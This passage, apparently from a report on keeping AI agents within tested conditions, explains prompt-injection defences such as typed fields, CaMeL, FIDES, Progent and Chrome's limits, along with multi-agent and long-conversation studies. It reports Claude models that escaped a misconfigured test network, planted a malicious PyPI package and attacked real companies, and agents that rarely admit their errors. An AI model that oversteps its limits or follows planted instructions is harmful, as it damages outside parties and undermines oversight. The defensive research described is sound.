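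VALID therefore suits a shop that wants to stop people using its agent as a free general assistant. To prevent wrong refunds, the shop has to limit a different output, the instruction that the agent sends to the payment system. Ordinary software can reject any refund that is above €100 or goes to an account other than the one used for the purchase, regardless of what the customer wrote.

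## Limiting what tools and documents feed into the agent

A shop can replace its customers' messages with a form, but its refund agent also reads text from other sources, such as the carrier's tracking page, a manufacturer's warranty terms or an invoice attached to an email. Outsiders write this text and can change it after the shop has tested the agent. Some may also plant instructions in it to get what they want from the agent.

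Databases once had a similar weakness. If a customer typed a database command into the surname box, a careless program would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, which works because database languages have a strict grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and that training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements showing that current models don't usefully separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixes this. A system prompt that tells the agent to ignore orders in web pages may lower the risk, but the shop can't rely on it.

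### Lists of permitted sources

The loosest restriction is a list of the sites, folders and senders the agent may read from. Ordinary software can enforce it before any text reaches the model, so clever wording can't bypass it. The refund agent's list might contain the shop's order database, the carrier's tracking site and a few manufacturers' warranty pages. That excludes nearly all of the web, including any page an attacker sets up to target the agent.

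Even when an address is on the approved list, several people may write what appears there. Parker (2025) warns in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that prompt injections can appear in user reviews and in third-party content embedded in a page. A tracking page might likewise show a delivery note that the sender typed. The list works best for sources where one trusted party writes everything.

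A permitted source can also change. If the carrier redesigns its tracking page, the address stays on the list, but the agent has been tested only on the old page. For material that changes slowly, such as warranty terms, the shop can save a copy, test the agent on it, and let the agent read only that copy until someone has tested a newer one. The agent will then sometimes apply outdated terms. Saved copies don't work for information that must be current, such as a parcel's location.

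### Filters that clean text

A filter removes planted instructions from a text and lets the rest through. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to do this. The model takes the agent's task as input along with the text, and removes only instructions that don't belong to the task. Simply deleting every imperative sentence would destroy useful content, such as the items on a to-do list or a customer's request to "please refund my card". The model was trained on examples of clean and attacked text, each paired with the correct output.

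The filter cut the success rate of attacks from over 40% to 2.2%, averaged over three benchmarks and counting only the most successful type of attack on each. It lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 1%. PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose model to find the injections, cut the success rate to 5.9% and lowered performance by about 4%. Repeating the task after the untrusted text cut the success rate to 22.8%.

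An attack success rate of 2.2% may be tolerable for a single email, but it is less so for a page that an attacker can keep rewriting. If each new wording had an independent 2.2% chance of working, an attacker who tried a hundred would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that a computer optimises against the model, and they concede that the most advanced of these break all existing defences.

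Detectors that reject suspicious text can also fail on attacks unlike their training examples. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three such detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. All three missed many attacks and flagged a lot of harmless text.

### Typed fields

A stricter design gives the agent no free text from the source at all. The operator defines a record with a few fields, each with a fixed set of possible values, and the agent sees only the record. For refunds, it could have three fields:

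- the reason for the return, with 5 options;
- the date of purchase, with 365 options;
- the amount claimed, in whole cents up to €500, with 50,000 options.

That makes 5 × 365 × 50,000 = 91,250,000 possible records. A record therefore carries about 26 bits of information (log₂ 91,250,000 ≈ 26.4), little more than three typed characters.

The shop tested its agent only on refunds up to €100 and orders from the last 90 days, which leaves 5 × 90 × 10,000 = 4.5 million possible records inside the range. Ordinary software can reject all other records by checking the refund amount and the order's age against these limits. The check doesn't use a learned score, so it makes no false rejections or misses as long as the record is correct.

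Testers can't try all 4.5 million records, but they can generate any of them, so they can choose which ones to sample. They might divide the range by the five reasons, nine ten-day periods and ten price bands, which gives 450 groups. With 3,000 tests, each group gets six or seven, and the testers can add more at the edges, such as €100.00 and day 90. The shop can also count how often real records fall into each group. If a group made up 0.2% of the tests but makes up 1% of use, the ratio B in the earlier bound on the deployment failure rate is at least 5.

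Testers can't plan a sample of free-text pages in a comparable way. Even if only two words could plausibly come next at each point, a 500-word page would have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Testers can still collect real pages, but they have no obvious way to sort them into groups within which the agent is equally likely to fail on every page.

A customer can fill in the record through a form, but when the information comes from an email or a web page, another language model usually fills it in. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built this way. In each, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't choose the agent's actions. It can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. The researchers also cap the number of values, because a long enough series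 of numbers could spell out a message.

For an agent that shops online, the quarantined model gives each product review a score from 0 to 10 for relevance and another for how strongly it supports the product. The agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews. For a calendar agent, an email becomes a list of proposed time slots. For an agent that repairs software, a bug report becomes a type of bug, a rough size for the repair, and the numbers of the files and lines to look at. A planning model then writes three possible repair plans from the clean code and this information. A judge that has read the report picks the best plan, but returns only that plan's number.

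| Agent | Tasks completed, free text | Tasks completed, typed fields | Attacks that succeeded, free text | Attacks that succeeded, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents succeeded as often as before, because everything they needed fitted into the fields. The third succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the explanations in real bug reports, which matter for the repair and can't be reduced to line numbers. They chose these fields after considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, so a first attempt would probably do worse.

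A record omits anything its designer did not think to ask for. If a customer writes that a kettle arrived dented and smells of burning when switched on, the refund agent receives only the word "damaged". The refund is correct, but a person who read the email would also have stopped selling the kettle. The shop should keep the original messages and have staff read some of them.

The zeros in the table mean that the agent obeyed none of the planted commands. Jacob and colleagues note that an attacker can still mislead the quarantined model into filling in false values. In the shopping agent, using the median gives some protection because one dishonest review among nine can't move it far, although five dishonest reviews can determine its value.

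### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some tasks need the text itself, for example when a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern for such tasks. A planning model chooses the actions without ever reading untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The planner can still move a text around by referring to it by name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, as implementations of the pattern.

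In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the program fetches the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A planted message in the channel can't add a step. If the program has conditional branches, the text the agent reads can influence which one runs, but the planner has written every branch in advance.

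The planted message can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and the people who may read it, and software checks the tags before every tool call. A rule might forbid sending messages to an address from an untrusted source. This would block the attack but also the legitimate task, because Bob's real address came from the same channel.

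Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than filters and defensive prompts. Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable where a wrong action would do serious damage. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not automatically extend to a team of agents.

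### FIDES step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to what it finds. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the model writes after reading untrusted text also counts as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results under a variable name and shows the planner only the name.

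Suppose a user asks the agent to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar:

1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES labels the emails untrusted, stores them, and gives the planner a variable name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the stored emails contain a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
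3. The planner looks at the answer, which carries a single bit of untrusted information.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. FIDES stores these details unseen under a second name.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the second name. FIDES checks the call against the operator's policy, fills in the details and creates the event.

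A malicious email can cause a false calendar entry or the wrong time for a real meeting, but it can't make the planner send the user's inbox to a stranger, because its instructions never reach the planner. Even a yes-or-no answer drawn from the email breaks a strict rule that only trusted data may influence an action, so the operator has to choose a policy that allows such answers.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model. They left out the restriction to fixed answers, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

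| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Hiding the text therefore prevented most of the successful attacks, but the policy was needed to stop the rest. The main benefit of hiding the text is that the agent can do more of its work under a strict policy. Travel was an exception, because most of its tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text.

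The drop in banking was large, from 98.8% to 52.5%, but Costa and colleagues explain that many of the failures were intended, since these tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right steps depend on what the tools return, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An operator can sort its own tasks this way to estimate in advance how much such a design would reduce task completion. FIDES also completed more of the travel tasks with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1 (68% instead of 41%), and current models would probably do better still.

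Hiding text can also leave the planner to guess. One task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

### Rules on tool calls

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, lets the agent read untrusted text but restricts its tool calls. A language model uses the user's request to write a list of permitted calls, and ordinary software blocks all others. The refund agent's payment limits are rules of this kind.

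The list of permitted tool calls sometimes has to change during a task. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. The model proposes new rules, and a logic solver checks whether they would permit any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, they need approval. If not, they take effect at once. If a later email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may write rules that allow this, but the solver will still classify the change as an expansion that needs approval.

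On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% when software approved every expansion automatically, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to do, but a hurried customer might check less carefully than a researcher.

Progent doesn't cover false statements in the agent's replies or attacks that stay within the permitted calls, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's brand. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that people often make mistakes when they write them by hand.

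### Honest but unusual documents

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent limit what a text can cause, but they don't check whether it resembles the texts in the agent's tests. Suppose the carrier starts to show dates in the American order, so that 03/04 means 4 March instead of 3 April. The quarantined model reads it the old way and enters a date a month too late. The date is valid, the program follows its plan, and the refund is within the permitted amount, yet the shop refunds an order that was too old. Costa and colleagues note that language models make such mistakes even when all the data are trustworthy.

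The limits still help, since the shop loses at most €100 per error and the money goes to the customer's own card. But the shop doesn't know how many errors to expect from the new page.

Typed fields split the agent into a part that reads and a part that decides, which at least makes it easier to locate the uncertainty. Suppose that in tests the reader fills in 2% of records wrongly, and the decider errs on 0.1% of correct records. Then at most 2.1% of cases go wrong. The decider's error rate should hold as long as the mix of records stays similar, which the shop can check by counting. The reader's error rate holds only for documents like the tested ones, and its input is still free text, so the shop should focus most of its effort there. It can run a detector for unfamiliar pages in front of the reader, and compare the extracted date and amount with its own order database, which would have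 caught the misread date immediately.

### Chrome's limits on its browsing agent

Google uses several of these measures in Chrome, which has an agent that can browse and fill in forms for the user. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome to Block Indirect Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) describes the limits Google announced in December 2025. A gating function selects the origins (roughly, websites) relevant to the task and sorts them into two sets. The agent can read sites in both sets but can click and type only on those in the second. It can also pass data only to the second set, which makes it harder for a malicious page to extract information from a site where the user has logged in.

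The agent needs the gating function's approval to add an origin to its list. The gating function does not see untrusted page content, so text on a page can't manipulate it into approving one. A second model, which also doesn't see the page, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. The user has to approve purchases, messages, sign-ins with saved passwords, and visits to sensitive sites such as banks.

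Choosing sites by task suits a general browsing agent better than a fixed list, because nobody can predict every site that users will need. But a relevant site may be unlike any that the agent handled in testing. For example, the agent might misread the calendar on a small hotel's booking page, even if that hotel is what the user wants.

In November 2026 Google's engineers announced plans for a prototype in which the browser, rather than each agent's developer, would enforce permissions on AI agents. According to Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026), an agent would start with few permissions and request access to particular sites and actions. A user could let it read a page without letting it click or type. Google has given no release date. The permissions might be too coarse, since an agent allowed to click could press a button that deletes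 data as easily as one that opens the next page.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a sealed test environment with thousands of simulated websites. When the agent goes to a site's real address, the software intercepts the connection and serves an imitation. The agent's mistakes therefore harm nobody, and every run starts from the same state. Engineers can also plant attacks in a page's text, images or hidden labels.

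### When a test environment is open to the internet

Such a test is safe only if the agent can't reach the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which this condition was not met. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up, which an outside company had built, left the internet accessible.

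- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
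- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. This is standard for such exercises and relies on a closed network. The sentence about internet access described that restriction but did not enforce it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been closed as intended.

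Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued the task recklessly. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable.

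Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from various points in its exercise with altered evidence. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is a strong reason not to let an agent judge whether it is still inside its tested conditions, since its answer may depend on whether it is inclined to continue the task.

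Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic later built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because, before acting, the models wrote that they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

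Software can check the network more reliably than the model can. Before each run, a script can try to reach a few public addresses and cancel the run if any respond. That would probably have prevented these four incidents, but it wouldn't help where the agent needs the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. For such a test, the network has to block every address outside the exercise.

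## Limiting messages from other agents and the length of a run

A shop can't save a tested copy of another agent's replies as it can with a warranty page. Suppose its refund agent asks the carrier's agent whether a parcel has come back. The reply comes from a model that the carrier chose and can replace at any time. It also depends on the refund agent's question, so a vague question may lead to a vague reply and a longer exchange. Tests of the refund agent alone cover neither effect, even if they include recorded messages from the carrier's agent. An agent tested alone therefore leaves its validated range when it starts working with other agents, even though its own model, instructions and tools stay the same.

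Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a blog post on legal liability, describes systems in which one agent splits a request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, often from different companies. Agents can also follow other agents' bad behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that decided to continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification.

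### One agent and nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program, and the programmers couldn't message one another. The researchers repeated this with five Claude models, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

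The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. That would cost an average of $1,445 a patient even if it treated nobody else. Each agent or team therefore had to choose which goal to give up, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

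With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other four models. An operator could not have predicted the sepsis result from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on the news task.

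Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it less often than single agents did. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average lead from 24 points to 4. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

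The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team in the sepsis task, as an estimate across the models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 |
| Safety document that the manager writes before dividing the work | 15.2 |
| Safety lead, a programmer who is responsible for the whole program and may change any file | 26.4 |
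| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The group chat figure could be due to chance. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system didn't reliably help either. Combining the document and the lead also worked best on the news task, though with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below the single agent.

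These results complicate the case for input restriction. Each programmer received a narrow, well-defined subtask, which is what an operator would want for an agent tested on such subtasks. But the narrow assignments left nobody in charge of checking the whole program.

### Agents that serve different people

The programmers above shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and competed for something limited. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a budget of AI tokens, programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a shared meal or trip.

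The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings. The first two rows show percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic row shows the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
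| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered without reading it first. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. A stricter filter on messages would have made this problem worse, because the agent was already missing an input it needed.

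Other remedies worked in particular settings. For the token budget, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. In the clinic, the most effective remedy was a set of instructions, including one to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering alternatives. These instructions raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' rates without them. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

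### Testing the team

An operator therefore has to test the whole team with the same models, roles, message routes and number of agents as in deployment. Testing agents one at a time can find individual faults, but it misses effects that appear only in a group. For example, suppose each of ten agents chooses service A half the time. If they choose independently, about five will choose A. If they all respond to the same cue, either all ten will choose it or none will. Testing one agent gives the same 50% in both cases, although the load on the service is very different.

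*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compares groups of nine agents that all received the same number with groups whose members each received a different number from the same set. Agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the group results differed markedly. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar collective response to a shared warning and recommends testing populations of agents.

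Testing a team of agents takes many tokens. Each run of the whole team counts as one test, so 30 runs without a failure support an upper limit of only about 10% on the failure rate. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, the 3,000 runs needed to support a limit of 0.1% would use about 138 billion tokens for one average scenario. The operator would have to repeat much of this testing after replacing any member's model.

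### Limits on what agents send one another

An operator can reduce the number of situations to test by giving messages a fixed format, such as a parcel number and one of four delivery states. Typed fields stopped planted commands from reaching single agents, but neither team study tried them between agents. The clinic offers indirect evidence, because its agents could share information through patient notes and a calendar. For four of the five models, teams without direct messages did at least as well as teams with them. With Opus 5, success was 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them. But the agents sharing a token budget had no shared notes, and without messages they reached 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. A shared record can apparently replace free-form messages only if it holds the information the agents need.

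Like records filled in from documents, messages in a fixed format can still contain false information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs to their causes. Often, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. The median failure became visible five recorded steps after the original error.

Another option is to send all messages through a coordinator that forwards only what each agent needs, in a form that testers have tried, though neither study tested such a filter. The sepsis team already routed its work through a manager, so routing work through one agent is not enough unless that agent is also responsible for the whole result. A single coordinator that serves everyone removes the messages between agents, and it did better than the basic teams in all four of Paliskara and colleagues' settings. However, it has to read everyone's requests,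 which makes its input longer and may expose private information. It also can't be used when the agents belong to separate companies, like the shop and the carrier.

The main evidence for capping the number of agents comes from the token budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, or from an average of two or three agents per team to fewer than two. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. The clinic teams had 17 to 52 agents and still did well with good instructions, so a cap that suits one task may be wrong for another.

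Fixing the version of each model would stop unannounced changes. Neither study tested this, but the sepsis gaps, which ranged from 1 to 59 points among models from a single company, suggest that replacing a model could change a team's behaviour considerably. The shop can fix its own model's version for as long as the provider offers it. For the carrier's agent, the shop would need a contract requiring notice of changes, and it could stop accepting the agent's messages after each change until it had repeated its tests.

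### Length as load

An agent working alone still receives its own history as input, and that history grows as it works. The refund agent's range statement stopped at ten messages because the testers had not tried longer runs. An eleventh message may be ordinary, but it follows more text than any message in the tests did.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested models on tasks that a user reveals gradually. They split each instruction into parts and spread them over several turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. In a maths problem about making snowballs, for example, the first message asked how long the job would take, and later ones gave how fast the snowballs were made, how many were needed and how quickly they melted. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the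 model received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put the same parts into one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The models often answered before they had all the information, then relied on those early answers. Results also became much less predictable, as the gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction across two messages was enough to cause the problem.

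Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They blame a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, and report a method that significantly reduces the loss. Under either explanation, an operator who tests with complete, single-message requests will overestimate how well the agent handles customers who explain what they need over several messages.

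Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a different cause, the agent's own mistakes. They gave models a list that paired words with numbers. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

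Smaller models lost some accuracy as the history grew longer, even when it was entirely correct. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. An error therefore makes later errors more likely. Simple calculations of compounding error leave out this effect because they assume a constant error rate per step.

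Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by errors in their history. But reasoning did not protect the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested in conversations where the models received the task gradually. In the addition task, the model has everything it needs at each turn and can work out the new step separately. When it receives the task gradually, it also has to detect that information is missing.

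### Newer models

Models from 2026 still do worse in longer exchanges, though the loss varies widely. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use tools in a dialogue, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Other models lost between 2 and 16 points. For every model, most of the loss came at the first follow-up. Some of the loss may come from the grading, because the model that judged the answers didn't have the tool results from earlier requests and could have marked down correct information that an agent reused.

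*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measures how well models treat users in real conversations. Grok 4.7, the best of 16 models, broke at least one rule of conduct in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to break a rule, so the rise doesn't prove that its behaviour gets worse. But the ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.7 fifth on opening messages and eleventh over whole conversations. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that frontier models also perform worse when users revise their requests, and that the loss can last or grow as the conversation continues.

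Errors in the history are also a problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that performance fell by 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake in the text, and by 24% to 62% after five. Across seven open-weight models, more than three-quarters of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions repeated a mistake already in the text. Agents also rarely admit their errors. In *SecondChance* (2026), all models but one told the user about an error in at most 6% of runs on one benchmark when they had no recovery plan. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 74%.

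Deleting all of a model's earlier replies helps less than these figures suggest. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer the final message again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, padding the replacements to the original length did not change the gain, so the harm came from the replies' content.

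The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, so chance may explain some of these improvements. The finding still suggests that an operator should look for the harmful replies instead of deleting everything, but those replies are hard to identify during a conversation.

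### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft limited the length of chats soon after it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The model sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies, and Microsoft reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions. On 17 February it capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that the software would clear the text after each session. Most users found what they wanted within five turns, and about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

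Five days later, Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically have found the problems with long sessions. The company had in effect released the chatbot without a limit on session length, then added a cap to bring the chatbot back towards the conditions tested. The cap was a sensible emergency measure because software could enforce it immediately, and nobody needed to know why the model failed.

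Microsoft soon raised the cap to six turns per session and promised longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that Microsoft added tags to help the model distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions. The limit reached 20 turns in March and 30 on 1 June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). By September, a Microsoft executive had said that nobody reached 30 and that the limit mainly throttled bots and reminded users to start a new conversation for a new topic (OnMSFT, 2023).

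Microsoft supported its original cap with figures on how people used the chatbot. Those figures show how few users a cap would inconvenience, but an operator needs the error rate at each conversation length to raise a cap safely.

### Caps, fresh starts and summaries

A cap on turns would not prevent most of the loss that *ToolTurns* measured, because that loss occurs at the first follow-up. It is more useful against errors that accumulate over dozens of steps. One long web page can add more text than fifty short messages, so the operator should also cap total tokens. Caps also cut off legitimate long tasks and, like a rejected input, can leave a task half done, so the agent needs to know how many turns and tokens remain before it starts an irreversible step.

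A fresh context removes the old text and gives the model only what it needs to continue. Laban and colleagues' experiments, with scores averaged over four kinds of task, show how much this can help.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In parts, together in one new message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| In parts, over several messages | 59.1 | 50.4 |
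| Over several messages, each repeating the earlier parts | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Over several messages, with all parts repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when all the requirements were repeated at the end of the old conversation than when the same information was given in a new one. The old conversation evidently hurt performance even when the model had a complete list of requirements. However, starting fresh was easy in this experiment because the researchers already knew which parts mattered. In real use, a person or program has to select those parts, and the model won't have access to anything they leave out.

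A fresh start can also erase the record of what went wrong. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that had just made a failed tool call. Deleting the call and trying again made them 2.6 times as likely to repeat the exact same call, because this returned them to the situation that had produced it. Replacing the call with a short description of the error, which software wrote from the error data, eliminated exact repeats when the model always chose its most likely output. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), some agents did not stop when they should have once the failed exchange was removed.

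Summaries keep more than a fresh start but lose details, and the model that writes them can introduce errors. Suppose a customer bought two kettles and returned one, but the summary reads "customer returned the kettles". The refund agent no longer has the original message to check against, so it treats the error as fact. If each summary has a 2% chance of losing something the agent needs, the chance over a task with five summaries is nearly 10%.

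If testers ran the agent only on full conversations, they have no evidence about how it behaves when a one-paragraph summary, even an accurate one, replaces forty messages. Rewording alone can substantially lower performance. In Laban and colleagues' study, the three models most affected by rewording lost 8% to 14% of their score when they received the reworded parts in a single message. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up documents to answer questions and found that, for some systems, rewording caused much of the loss before any conversation began.

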